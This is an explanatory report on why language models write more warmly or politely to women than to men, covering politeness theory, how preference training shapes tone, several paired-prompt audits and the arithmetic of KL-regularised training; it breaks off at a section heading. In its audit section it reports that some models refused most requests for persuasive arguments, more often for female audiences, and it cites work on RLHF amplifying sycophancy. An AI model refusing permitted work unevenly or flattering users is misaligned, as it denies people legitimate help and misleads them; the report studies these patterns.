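# Why language models write more warmly or politely to some genders: imitation of training text or preferences learned from raters

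## Politeness, model training and the two explanations

Large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write a good deal of everyday correspondence, including emails, requests, letters of recommendation and replies to people who want advice. Their wording can change with a person's gender even when the rest of the request stays the same. In *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text*, Pauli, Barrett and colleagues (2026) asked Meta's model Llama 3.3 to write messages inviting a brother or a sister to learn a language together. The brother's message began "Hey bro" and went on to careers, while the sister's began "I'd love for you to join me" and went on to quality time together.

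The politeness gap is how much more often or more strongly a model uses warm or polite forms for women than for men when the request is otherwise the same. To measure it, researchers send a model many paired prompts, which are two requests identical except for gender, and look for an average difference in the responses. A single pair is weak evidence because a model will usually write two different messages even when given the same request twice.

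A general account of why chat models are so friendly doesn't explain the politeness gap, because a model could be equally warm to everyone. An explanation has to show how gender affects the wording and why the extra warmth goes to women.

There are two main possible explanations for why language models write more warmly or politely to some genders. Models learn to write by reproducing human text, and people may write more warmly to women. Models also learn from raters who compare the models' answers and pick the better one, and those raters may like warm wording, or like it more when a woman is involved. To clarify what each explanation implies, this section describes what politeness is and how a chat model acquires its tone.

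### Politeness, warmth, formality and respect

Linguists mean more by politeness than "please" and "thank you". In the 1970s Robin Lakoff proposed three rules: don't impose, give the other person options, and be friendly (recounted in Chen, *Chinese Politeness*). Most later work starts from the theory in Brown and Levinson's *Politeness* (1987), which counts both "polite friendliness and polite formality" as politeness.

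Their central notion is face, which Haugh and Kádár (2013), in *Understandings of Politeness*, explain as two desires that people attribute to one another. Negative face is the desire to act without interference, and positive face is the desire for approval. A request threatens negative face, because it asks someone to do something they hadn't planned to do. A criticism threatens positive face. Politeness is the work a speaker does to reduce the threat, and it comes in two corresponding kinds:

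- Positive politeness builds rapport. The speaker claims common ground, shows interest, pays a compliment.
- Negative politeness avoids imposing. The speaker hedges, apologises, asks indirectly, or acknowledges the other person's status. ("Negative" carries no disapproval here.)

*A computational approach to politeness with application to social factors* (Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Sudhof and colleagues, 2013) gives examples of both positive and negative politeness from requests between Wikipedia editors. "Nice work so far on your rewrite" is positive politeness, and "Sorry to bother you" is negative. *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (Zhao and Hawkins, 2025) applies the same distinction to AI systems. An assistant with doubts about a plan might be polite and warm by opening with "I love your creativity here", or polite without warmth by saying it is "somewhat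 concerned that this approach might not be optimal".

Warmth, meaning wording that expresses affection, care or encouragement, is narrower than politeness. Most warmth falls under positive politeness, but positive politeness isn't always warm. "Hey bro" is positive politeness because it signals that the speaker and listener belong to the same group, but it expresses little tenderness. The message to the brother in the opening example was matey, but no ruder than the one to his sister.

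Formality, meaning distance and correctness, is distinct from warmth, and greater warmth often comes with less formality. *Power & Solidarity*, a Truman State University teaching page on conversation, gives the example of a stranger who walks into an office and hears "Good morning, Ma'am", while an acquaintance hears "Hi, Maggie! How're you?" The second greeting is warmer and less formal. According to the page, as people grow closer, the politeness of solidarity increases and the politeness of deference may fall away. A model could therefore be warmer to women and more formal to men, and a researcher who measured only warmth would describe the gap differently from one who measured only formality.

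Respect, or deference, causes the most confusion. It means acknowledging someone's standing, as with "sir" or a professional title. Jucker, in *Positive and negative face as descriptive categories in the history of English*, takes up the suggestion that negative politeness combines deference and non-imposition, and that scholars should separate them. A writer can defer without leaving any choice ("Sir, send the form today") or leave a choice without deferring ("no worries if not"). Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues use "deference" for praise of someone's work and classify it as positive politeness, whereas Brown and Levinson classify raising the hearer's status as negative politeness.

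The claim that a model is "more polite" to women depends on what the researchers mean by "polite". Pauli and colleagues define a polite tone as deferential, hedged and respectful, an affectionate tone as one of care and emotional support, and a formal tone as structured and professional. Their "polite" is close to negative politeness, and warmth falls under "affectionate". Other researchers may use "polite" to mean friendly. Ordinary readers also differ, and Haugh and Kádár stress that even people from the same social group can disagree about whether a remark is polite. A rater who finds an answer "nicer" is applying an everyday sense of politeness, which may not match the researcher's.

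### Whose gender

The gender in a request can be that of the user, the recipient of a message, or a person the text describes. For example, a woman may mention her gender while asking for advice about a bad performance review, or someone may want help with an email to a colleague. In a letter of recommendation, the person described is the student, but someone else will read the letter.

The model answers a user in the voice of an assistant, but it drafts an email in the voice of the user. The user knows the recipient and the model doesn't, so extra warmth in the email could be just what the user would have written. In a recommendation, warm words are often part of the content. Calling a student "caring" makes a claim about her, and it may take the place of a claim about her research.

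The two explanations also apply differently depending on whether the person addressed is the recipient of a drafted message or the model's user. People have been writing letters to women for centuries, and letters and emails have customary greetings, titles and closings, such as "Dear Ms" or "Warm regards", so a model has plenty to imitate when it drafts a message. Human text contains far less that resembles an AI assistant answering a user, so for that role the model has to draw on similar material such as advice columns, forums and customer service. Raters who chat with a model and then judge its replies are also the users receiving any warmth, whereas the warmth in a draft email is meant for somebody else.

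A single request can involve all three roles, as when a woman asks for a reference for a male student, addressed to a female professor. Evidence about one role doesn't apply to another without further argument.

### How a chat model gets its tone

Training starts with pretraining. The developer gathers an enormous body of text, much of it by human writers, and adjusts the model to predict each word, or piece of a word, from the words before it. Nobody grades the model's prose at this stage, since the text itself supplies the right answer. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and so has no single tone. After "Dear Ms Alvarez," it will write what tends to follow such an opening, which could be a note of condolence or a final demand for payment, depending on what came earlier.

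Supervised fine-tuning turns this model into one that answers requests. People write example answers, and the developer trains the model to reproduce them by the same next-word procedure. The model is still imitating text, but from a much smaller and more deliberate collection. Developers can also take example answers from another model, in which case the new model imitates that model's manner. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic did without this stage. Anthropic started with a model trained to behave as if sample dialogues with a helpful assistant preceded every conversation. The paper contrasts this with OpenAI's InstructGPT, which did have a supervised stage.

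Raters influence a model through preference data, which consist of pairs of answers to the same request, marked to show which one a rater preferred. Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers chat with a model about any task it could do in text, including writing and editing documents. At each turn, the workers saw two possible replies and chose the more helpful and honest one. The researchers deliberately let the workers interpret "helpful" for themselves and gave no instruction to reward or ignore warmth. Roughly twenty workers produced about 80% of the data.

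In this procedure, both answers in a pair respond to the same request, so a rater never compares a message to a woman with the same message to a man. If raters want more warmth for women, it can show only across many comparisons, with the warmer answer winning more often when the request involves a woman. Bai and colleagues also discarded every comparison in which the worker had expressed only the weakest degree of preference, and they gave the rest equal weight. A slight preference for a friendly closing would therefore not have appeared in their data if the answers were otherwise equal, but it could still have tipped a choice that the worker felt more strongly about for other reasons. Raters also chose only between answers that models had written.

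The next step is to train a reward model on the preference data. The model takes in a request and an answer and produces a score, and training pushes the score of the chosen answer above that of the rejected one. It can then score answers to requests that no rater saw. Because the request is part of its input, it can learn to score a style higher in one setting than in another. Bai and colleagues built theirs from pretrained language models, so an association between women and warmth in a reward model could come from the raters or from the pretraining text.

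In reinforcement learning, the assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. No human needs to read these answers. Bai and colleagues also repeated the whole process, updating their models about once a week and sending them back to the crowdworkers, who were then judging models that earlier choices had already shaped. The overall method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

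Direct preference training achieves a similar result to RLHF without a separate reward model. In its best-known form, direct preference optimisation (DPO), the developer trains the assistant on pairs of answers that raters have compared, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with a frozen copy of the earlier model as the reference point. Raters' choices can therefore influence the assistant, as they can in RLHF. In this report, "preference training" refers to both methods.

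A language model can also replace the human rater. The developer gives it two answers, often with written principles, and it picks the better one. Other reinforcement learning needs no rater, human or model, such as when a program runs code the model wrote and checks whether it works. All training after pretraining, including these methods, is called post-training.

### The two explanations

According to the imitation explanation, the model learned the gap by reproducing patterns in human text or example answers. This explanation requires few assumptions. Pretraining pushes a model to match what people write in a given context, including the recipient's gender. If people write more affectionately to women, a model that didn't would predict text less accurately, and training would correct it. No one has to intend or notice this outcome. Post-training only has to leave the pattern in place,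 which is plausible if few of the example answers or comparisons involve it. Imitation would also naturally explain why models from rival companies might resemble one another, since the companies hire different raters but train on much of the same public text.

According to the rater explanation, the gap comes from raters' judgements, which reach the model through preference training. Its defenders can point out that a base model is able to write in almost any tone, so something after pretraining must have produced the obliging tone of a chat assistant. Preference training is an obvious candidate. A rater told nothing more specific than "choose the more helpful answer" will rely on a personal sense of what a good message sounds like, which may well include the idea that one writes more gently to a woman. The rater needn't hold any view about gender or be aware of the habit. A reward model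 can learn even a slight tilt in the choices, and reinforcement learning can then amplify it over a vast number of answers that no person checks.

In a weaker version of the rater explanation, raters like warm wording equally for everyone. This would make a model warmer overall, but it isn't obvious that it would create or widen a gap between genders. That depends on what the model already tended to write for women and for men, so this version relies partly on imitation. Such a mixture is quite plausible. A model could learn from human text to use affectionate phrases more readily for women, and raters could then favor responses that contain them.

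Example answers written by contractors strictly belong to the imitation explanation, because the model learns to reproduce them. It is still useful to separate them from pretraining text. Contractors follow a brief about how an assistant should sound, and a gap from this source would reflect the habits of a few hired writers. The developer could change it by editing a modest set of documents. The gap would also appear only after pretraining, so someone comparing models carelessly might attribute it to the raters.

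AI raters are harder to assign to one of the two explanations. Their judgements are used in preference training just as a human's would be. But an AI rater learned what a suitable message is from its own training, so if it favours warmth towards women, that preference originally came from human text, earlier human raters, or both.

The developer may also have chosen the tone on purpose. Companies can ask for friendliness in their instructions to contractors and raters, in the principles they give an AI rater, or in a system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation). An instruction to be warm applies to everybody, so by itself it explains the general friendliness but not the gap between genders. An instruction to suit the tone to the reader could produce a gap without mentioning women, because the model has to rely on what it learned earlier in training to decide what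 suits them.

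## Differences found by changing only the gender in a prompt

### How a paired-prompt audit works

To measure the politeness gap, an auditor can use paired prompts, which are two requests that differ only in gender. The auditor sends them in separate conversations and scores both answers for qualities such as warmth or formality. Since only the gender differs, an average difference too large to be chance must come from the gender cue. Comparing messages that people have already asked a model to write for women and for men can't isolate this effect, because people want different things from different recipients. A note to a grandmother will usually be warmer than a note to a plumber, even if the model has no gender bias.

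In *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics*, Du, Borchers and Cukurova (2025) measured how much feedback varies by chance by asking models for feedback on 300 student essays a second time, with nothing changed. Other auditors instead use a statistical test of whether the differences lean in one direction more than chance would explain.

Auditors also have to choose how to signal gender. They can use a plain statement ("the student is female"), a name, or something subtler, and audits that look similar have produced different results because of this choice.

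### Thirteen models and 300 requests

Pauli and colleagues ran the most detailed audit of how wording changes with the recipient's gender. They had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 draft requests for personal messages and political arguments, and kept 150 of each. In the message requests, they put "female" or "male" before the recipient, so a request about swapping lunch shifts with a coworker became one about a female coworker and one about a male coworker. In the argument requests, they specified a female or male audience. Just over half of the messages were for friends, neighbours, siblings and partners, and about a third were for bosses, teachers and colleagues.

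The 13 models included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and several versions of Llama and Qwen. The newest dates from August 2025, so all are older than the leading models of late 2026. Each model had to answer in two or three sentences, and a standing instruction described it as a skilled rhetorician who knows how to persuade "different target groups". That instruction encourages a model to tailor its wording to the reader, so the gap could well be smaller in ordinary use.

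An LLM judge, meaning a language model that rates the texts under study, did the scoring. The judge was GPT-4o. It saw the two answers side by side, without the requests, and rated how they differed in 19 categories, from 3 (much more in text A) to −3 (much more in text B). LLM judges sometimes favour whichever text comes first, so the judge rated every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. If *a* is the first rating and *b* the second, the score for the pair is

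(*a* − *b*) / 2

If a judge always gave the first text an extra point, *a* and *b* would be too high by the same amount, and the extra points would cancel. The mean difference for a category is the average of these scores over all pairs, and it is positive when the women's versions have more of the quality.

The same broad pattern appeared in messages and in arguments, and across the models, although not every category reached statistical significance in every model.

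| Group of categories | More for women | More for men | Outside the consistent pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhetorical appeals | emotion (pathos) | logic (logos) | credibility (ethos) |
| Principles of persuasion | liking | | reciprocity, commitment, authority, scarcity, social proof |
| Orientation | communal | agentic | |
| Goals | relational | instrumental | identity |
| Tone | affectionate, polite | direct | formal, playful |

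"Communal" and "agentic" are terms from social psychology. "Communal" means concerned with relationships and care, and "agentic" means concerned with achievement and independence. The tone row is the most relevant to the politeness gap. Women's versions were more affectionate and also more hedged and deferential, so the gap appears whether politeness means affection or hedging and deference.

The differences are small. For Llama 3.3, the averages reach about 0.2 of a point in either direction for messages and range from about −0.4 to 0.6 for arguments, on a scale where 1 means "slightly more". The judge had instructions to avoid zero if it could find any minor difference, so a score of 1 may reflect a very small difference. An average of 0.2 could arise if the judge rated the woman's message slightly warmer in 60% of pairs and the man's slightly warmer in the other 40%.

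In Llama 3.3's messages, "dear" appeared 12 times to women and once to men, and "wonderful" appeared 12 times to women and three times to men. "Hey" appeared 32 times in the messages to men and 16 times in those to women, while "bro" appeared seven times, only in messages to men. In individual pairs, the message to the man can still be more polite. When asked to persuade a teacher to hold class outdoors, the model began its message to the woman with "Dear teacher", but it called the man "sir" and asked him whether the idea would be possible.

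In the arguments, changing the gender altered the subject matter as well as the tone. When arguing against a carbon tax, Llama 3.3 wrote about household budgets and single mothers for women, and about job losses in male-dominated industries for men. A judge could reasonably call the women's version more communal, but this has little to do with politeness. The messages are therefore better evidence for a politeness gap, even though the largest differences for Llama 3.3 were in the arguments. Pauli and colleagues also excluded GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Claude Opus 4.1 from the arguments because these models refused so many of the requests. All three refused more often when the audience was female. GPT-5 refused 85% of requests for a female audience and 69% for a male audience.

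To compare models, Pauli and colleagues added up the absolute values of the 19 mean differences. For messages, GPT-5 had a significantly larger total than GPT-4.1. The ranking depends heavily on the task, though. In the plotted results, DeepSeek-R1 has the largest total for messages but a middling one for arguments, while Llama 3.3 is near the bottom for messages and second from the top for arguments. Answer length doesn't seem to explain the differences between models, since those that wrote longer answers didn't have significantly larger totals.

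The total is a crude measure. It gives a difference in appeals to scarcity the same weight as a difference in affection. It would also be expected to be above zero even for a model with no gap, because random differences add to it regardless of their direction. If the scores of single pairs had a standard deviation of 1, chance alone would produce a total of about 1.2 from 150 pairs. The totals in the study range from roughly 2 to 4.

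### Whether the judge reads warmth into "sister"

The judge, GPT-4o, is a language model with a training history much like that of the models it rated, and it may also associate women with warmth. It might rate a text containing "sister" as warmer than one containing "brother" even when the wording is equally warm. The difference found in the audit would then come from the judge's stereotype rather than from the model that wrote the message.

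To check whether gendered words were affecting the judge's results, Pauli and colleagues masked them by hand in Llama 3.3's answers, replacing "woman" or "man" with something like "human", and ran the judge again. The order of the 19 categories, from most female to most male, hardly changed. The rank correlation between the original and masked results was 0.991 for messages and 0.987 for arguments, where 1 means an identical order. Only 11% of the women's messages and 13% of the men's contained a gendered term, so such words could not have affected the results for most messages even before masking. The arguments were a harder test because 98% of the women's versions and 73% of the men's contained gendered terms.

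A rank correlation, however, does not show whether masking shrank the differences. If masking had cut every difference in half, the order of the categories would be the same and the correlation would still be 1. Checking for this would require the size of each difference before and after masking. Masking also doesn't fully hide gender, since a reader can guess the audience of an argument about reproductive rights without seeing the word "women". A more direct check would be to give the judge the same text twice, once with "sister" and once with "brother", so that any difference in the scores would come from the judge.

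Pauli and colleagues also used a different judge, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, which ranked the categories similarly (correlations of 0.852 and 0.814). This agreement is weaker support than the masking test, since two language models could easily share a stereotype.

Human readers gave more independent support. Seven volunteers compared Llama 3.3's messages and eleven paid workers compared its arguments, with the women's and men's versions in random order. For each pair, they chose which text was warmer or more caring and which was more practical or direct. They picked the women's version as warmer significantly more often, and the men's as more direct. They agreed very little on individual pairs, with an agreement score as low as 0.09, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is full agreement. Low agreement would be expected if the difference were slight and spread across many messages.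 The readers may also associate women with warmth, but counts of words such as "wonderful" don't depend on that association and show the same pattern.

### Sixteen languages

Pauli and colleagues repeated the message test in 15 languages besides English, using only GPT-5 mini. They kept the requests in English and told the model to answer in another language, such as Danish, Khmer or Turkish. The differences between women's and men's versions had the same direction in every language but varied in size. The total difference was significantly larger for Chinese than for every other language except English. When the researchers translated the answers into English and had GPT-4o judge them again, the total changed by less than 20% for every language except Vietnamese, where it changed by about half.

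Pauli and colleagues matched each of the 15 languages to a country and found no correlation between the gaps and the United Nations' Gender Inequality Index, on which Denmark ranks 1st and Cambodia 136th. A simple form of the imitation explanation would instead predict larger gaps in languages whose speakers live in more unequal societies.

This is only weak evidence against imitation. The test covers one model and 15 data points, and the index measures factors such as health and political representation, which may have little to do with how people write to one another. A model could also learn a habit in English, from text or from raters, and repeat it in Danish.

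### One base model, two kinds of post-training

Two of the 13 models, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B Instruct and the Allen Institute for AI's Tülu 3 70B, started from the same base model, Llama 3.1 70B, and each organisation then did its own post-training. Pauli and colleagues found a larger total gap for Llama Instruct than for Tülu on both sets of requests. The difference is statistically significant for arguments but not for messages.

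Since pretraining was identical, it can't account for the difference on arguments. If the difference is real, something in post-training changed the size of the gap. This fits the rater explanation, but it fits others equally well, because the two organisations used different example answers as well as different preference data. Pauli and colleagues tested only the finished models, so their results can't separate the effects of the two. Without a test of the base model, it is also unclear whether Meta's post-training widened an existing gap or the Allen Institute's narrowed it.

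The comparison may also be weak evidence about politeness, because the total covers all 19 categories and the significant result comes from the arguments, where subject matter changes along with tone. On the messages, which are closer to the question, the totals after two different courses of post-training did not differ significantly. This could be because the gap was inherited from pretraining, or because the two sets of raters or example writers had similar habits.

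### Feedback on school essays

In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) studied feedback on student essays and used no LLM judge for their main results. They took 600 persuasive essays by eighth-grade students, half about compulsory community service and half about a supposed face on Mars. They asked four models (GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B) to act as an English teacher and comment on each essay. One version of the prompt described the student as female, another described the student as male, and a third gave no description.

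They then compared the words in the comments using log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If a word makes up 20 of every 10,000 words written to girls and 10 of every 10,000 written to boys, its odds are about twice as high for girls, and the difference in log-odds is about 0.69. Rare words can produce large differences by accident, so they pulled the estimates for these words towards the average for all the comments and checked whether the remaining difference was large compared with its uncertainty.

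The models used "love", "wonderful", "appreciate", "empathy", "we", "consider" and "may" more often with supposed girls, and "try", "explain", "specific", "proofread", "data" and "contradict" more often with supposed boys. Llama 3.1 8B told one supposed girl, "I love your confidence in expressing your opinion!" GPT-3.5 Turbo, acting as a teacher, wrote of the benefits to "girls like us". The girls' list again contains both positive politeness, in words such as "love" and "wonderful" that express warmth, and negative politeness, in "consider" and "may", which soften a suggestion.

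Tan and colleagues conclude that girls received more praise and less constructive criticism than boys for the same essays. They based this on the word lists and on reading comments, and didn't count how many comments praised or criticised. They did measure how often the models used the 20 words most typical of feedback to girls. With no gender in the prompt, these words made up 6.08% of the text, excluding very common words and words about the essay topics. The share rose by 0.58 percentage points when the prompt called the student female and fell by 0.35 when it called the student male, so the models' default use of these words was between the two.

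The gender effect is the smallest of any student description in the study. Calling a student unmotivated raised the share of words typical for that group by 4.26 points. The gender figure may also be somewhat too high, because the researchers picked the 20 words that differed most and then measured the difference in the same comments.

Du and colleagues also used 600 student essays, with six models. They converted each piece of feedback into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how far apart the feedback for male and female authors was. Only the GPT and Llama models reacted to a stated gender. Tan and colleagues tested only those two families, so their finding may not extend to Gemini or DeepSeek. The direction of the difference is also less clear, because Du and colleagues describe the feedback under male cues as more supportive of the student's autonomy and the feedback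 under female cues as more controlling. That is hard to reconcile with girls getting "consider" and boys getting "try".

### Formality, names and writing style

Islam (2026), in *Who Gets Which Message?*, found that Llama 3.3 wrote more formally to women than to men, although greater warmth often comes with less formality. Islam had GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large 2.1 each write 440 short messages about climate and energy policy, aimed at men or women of a given age and region. A separate program trained to recognise formal English scored the messages. The difference for Llama 3.3 was statistically significant (t = −3.234, p = 0.001) and about 0.3 of a standard deviation. GPT-4o and Mistral also wrote more formally to women, but their differences could have been chance.

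The words most typical of Llama 3.3's messages to men included "guy", "dude" and "bro", which may explain much of the result. Pauli and colleagues also found "hey" and "bro" in its messages to men. The two studies used different tasks, but the model seems to be chummy with men, and more affectionate and more proper with women.

The gender difference in hedging was more consistent across models than the difference in formality. Islam counted words of certainty, such as "will" and "must", and hedges, such as "might" and "could". All three models hedged significantly more when writing to women. But Mistral also gave women slightly more direct commands, so the same model can be more polite to women by one measure and less polite by another.

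The prompts in these studies state the gender outright. Real users seldom do that, and a model may have only a name to infer it from. When Tan and colleagues replaced the descriptions with names such as Emily or Juan, the effects were smaller and less consistent. Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, took 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters, told the model to sign off with a common man's or woman's name, and found virtually no effect of names. The name belonged to the sender, so the result is only weak evidence of how a model treats a woman who receives the email.

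The user's writing style made much more difference. Van Koevering and Field had GPT-4 rewrite each request in two ways. One version had features that linguists have found more often in women's writing, such as hedges, tag questions ("isn't it?"), "we" and "our", and adjectives like "lovely". The other was more direct and used "I" and "my". Four models answered the first version in plainer, less formal language than the second. The replies didn't differ significantly in politeness, even though the rewritten requests differed greatly in politeness.

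This isn't quite a test of gender, since a man who hedges would get the same reply. Van Koevering and Field checked whether the models were copying the style of the request, and found that the formality of an email request explained under 4% of the variation in the formality of the reply. In their example, the request that began "Let's compose an email together" got a chatty offer of help before the draft, while the direct request got only the email. Such a preamble is another possible cause, since it could make a reply score as less formal even if the email itself were just as formal.

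Less formal replies to a user with a style associated with women don't contradict more formal messages to women as recipients.

### Agreement and disagreement between models

Pauli and colleagues found a difference in the same direction in all 13 models, which is notable because models disagree about gender in other tasks. Bolzoni and Capraro (2026), in *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, tested ten models from nine companies on tasks that did not measure politeness. In one task, they showed the models childlike sentences about things like dolls and action figures and asked who might have written them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Mistral Small 4 attributed stereotypically boyish sentences to girls more often than they attributed girlish ones to boys. Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 did the reverse, and the other five showed no significant difference.

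In a second task, the models rated from 1 to 7 whether it would be acceptable to abuse or torture someone to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. GPT-5.5's average rating was 1.04 for abusing a woman and 6.10 for abusing a man. Llama 4 Scout always answered 1 and DeepSeek V4-Flash always answered 7, whatever the victim's gender. If gender had such varied effects on politeness, some of the 13 models should have been warmer to men. The models' agreement on politeness suggests a common cause, but that cause could be either training text or rater preferences, since companies train on overlapping text and may hire raters with similar tastes.

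Researchers who audit outputs have suggested conflicting causes. Tan and colleagues reason that models learn from human writing and so echo the biases of human teachers. Fulgu and Capraro, who found gender asymmetries in three GPT models in 2024, blamed fine-tuning methods such as RLHF rather than the training text, according to Bolzoni and Capraro. The audits alone do not establish either explanation. An audit can show that a gap exists, its direction and how much it varies, but it tests a model already shaped by both pretraining text and raters. Llama 3.3's habit of writing "Dear" to women and "hey" to men, for example, could come from old letters in the training text or from raters who liked the result.

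## What each explanation predicts, in arithmetic

A standard formula relates a model's habits before and after preference training, so researchers can use it to derive testable numerical predictions from each explanation of the politeness gap.

### The training formula

The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model keeps the new one close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the model from giving the same few answers every time. Training therefore tries to maximise

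average reward − (1/β) × divergence from the starting model

The divergence (in full, the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the new probabilities are from the old ones, and is zero if nothing has changed. The best possible solution has a simple form:

new probability = starting probability × exp(β × reward) / *Z*

- The starting probability is how likely the model was to give this answer to this request before preference training. The starting model has usually been through supervised fine-tuning, so this number reflects both pretraining text and example answers.
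- The reward is the score for this answer to this request.
- β sets how hard training pushes for reward. A large β means a weak penalty.
- exp is the exponential function, so each extra point of reward multiplies the probability by the same factor.
- *Z* is whatever number makes the probabilities of all possible answers to the request add up to 1.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses this form of the formula. Many other papers, including *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), use β for the penalty itself and divide the reward by it. *Direct Preference Optimization* also showed that DPO aims at the same solution as RLHF, so the arithmetic below applies to both.

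*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the formula as updating a prior belief, the starting model, with evidence, the reward. This roughly matches the two explanations, since the starting probability reflects what the model learned by imitation and the reward reflects what it learned from raters. The match is imperfect because reward models can inherit leanings from their own base models, as Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*.

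### From single answers to a gap between genders

Suppose that a model closes every letter in either a warm or a neutral way, that all warm closings get one reward and that all neutral closings get another. Let *d* be the extra reward for warmth, meaning the warm reward minus the neutral one. Dividing the formula for a warm closing by the formula for a neutral one removes *Z*, and taking logarithms gives

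log-odds of warmth after = log-odds before + β × *d*

This holds separately for letters to women and letters to men. Subtracting the men's equation from the women's gives the change in the gap:

log-odds gap after = log-odds gap before + β × (*d* for women − *d* for men)

A reward is gender-blind if *d* is the same for both genders, and gendered if it differs. A gender-blind reward does not change the log-odds gap, however much raters like warmth.

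A reward model could also give every letter to a woman a higher score, whether the letter is warm or neutral. This bonus wouldn't affect the gap, because it is added to both scores and cancels. Rafailov and colleagues proved more generally that adding any amount that depends only on the request leaves the best solution unchanged. To contribute to the gap, the reward has to favour warm over neutral wording more strongly when the recipient is a woman.

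### A gender-blind reward can widen the gap and then shrink it

Suppose that before preference training, a model uses warm closings in 10% of letters to women and 5% of letters to men. The odds are 1 to 9 and 1 to 19, so the log-odds are about −2.20 and −2.94, a gap of 0.75. Raters then reward warmth equally in letters to women and men.

| Added to the log-odds for both | Warm to women | Warm to men | Gap in percentage points | Log-odds gap |
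|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 5% | 5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 69% | 51% | 18 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 98% | 96% | 2 | 0.75 |

For the middle row, exp(3) is about 20, so the women's odds rise from 1/9 to about 20/9 and the men's from 1/19 to about 20/19. The gap in percentage points more than triples, even though raters treated both genders the same. With twice the push, nearly everyone gets a warm closing and the gap almost disappears.

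The percentage gap changes because the reward adds little to the probability of a form that the model rarely uses, since there is little to multiply, or of one that it almost always uses, since the probability is already close to 100%. Shapira and colleagues showed that when the push is weak, a form's probability changes by roughly β × *d* × *p* × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the starting probability. *p* × (1 − *p*) is 0.09 for the women's letters and 0.0475 for the men's, so the women's rate at first rises almost twice as fast. In this example, the gap peaks at about 18 points when the reward has added 2.6 to the log-odds. When it has added 5.1, the rates are 95% and 90%, and the gap is back to five points.

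This means that raters who like warmth equally for everyone, as in the weaker version of the rater explanation, can't create a gap. But they can make a small inherited gap much more visible, or hide it. In the last row of the table, the original difference remains in the neutral closings, which men get about twice as often as women (4.5% against 2.2%).

A researcher who compares only percentages before and after preference training could therefore easily blame raters for a bias they don't have. Comparing log-odds avoids this mistake but requires counts of how often a model uses a form, so the average scores an LLM judge gave in the audit by Pauli and colleagues can't go straight into the formula.

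### A gendered reward can create a gap

Now suppose the model initially writes warm closings in 5% of letters to both women and men, and raters reward warmth only towards women. If the reward adds 3 to the log-odds of a warm closing for women and nothing for men, the women's rate rises to 51% and the men's stays at 5%. The log-odds gap grows from 0 to 3.

A much weaker preference would be enough for a gap like the one in the first example. Adding 0.75 to the women's log-odds raises their rate from 5% to 10%, the first model's rate for women before preference training. A model that started at 5% for both genders would also reach the table's 69% and 51% if the reward added 3.75 to the log-odds for women and 3 for men. No audit of closings could tell the two finished models apart, although the first inherited its gap from the training text and the second got it from a gendered reward.

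The formula also gives a rough idea of how biased raters would have to be. Reward models usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the log-odds that a rater prefers one answer to another equal the difference in their rewards. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) reports experiments with penalties of 0.1, 0.5 and 1, which correspond to a β of 10, 2 and 1 here. If β is 1, raters would have to pick the warm closing 95% of the time, all else being equal, to add 3 to the model's log-odds. If β is 10, 57% is enough.

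A gender difference requires an even smaller rater preference. With a β of 10, if raters picked the warm closing 52% of the time for women and 50% for men, the model's rate of warm closings for women would rise from 5% to 10%. This makes the rater explanation more plausible than it may sound. It also makes the explanation harder to check by studying raters directly, since no rater would notice such a habit and a survey would need thousands of comparisons to detect it.

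### The predictions side by side

Pure imitation predicts that the gap exists before preference training and matches the gap in the text. If people close 10% of letters to women and 5% of letters to men warmly, an ideal imitator does the same. Real models only approximate this, since supervised fine-tuning can leave outputs either less varied or more varied than the text they imitate, depending on the model and the data, according to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026). Pure imitation also predicts that preference training doesn't change the gap, because warm and neutral closings get the same reward. With equal rewards, the ratio between the probabilities of two answers stays the same even if the penalty for departing from the original model is very weak, as GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed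 to Mode Collapse*.

If preference training rewards warmth regardless of gender, the model should become warmer to both women and men. The gap between them should stay the same in log-odds, though it may grow or shrink in percentage points. Such a reward can't create a gap where there was none, or make a model that was warmer to women become warmer to men.

If the reward is gendered, training should change the log-odds gap itself, by an amount proportional to β. This change can create a gap where there was none or reverse an existing one. The same warm closing should also raise the reward model's score more when the letter is to a woman.

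These effects can occur together. A model could inherit a gap of 0.75 from its training text and gain another 0.5 from a gendered reward, while a general preference for warmth raises both rates. Using the equation to divide the final gap of 1.25 between the explanations is more useful than choosing only one.

### Where the formula fails

Korbak and colleagues distinguish training that aims at the wrong target from training that fails to reach its target. Either failure can make one explanation of the politeness gap look like the other.

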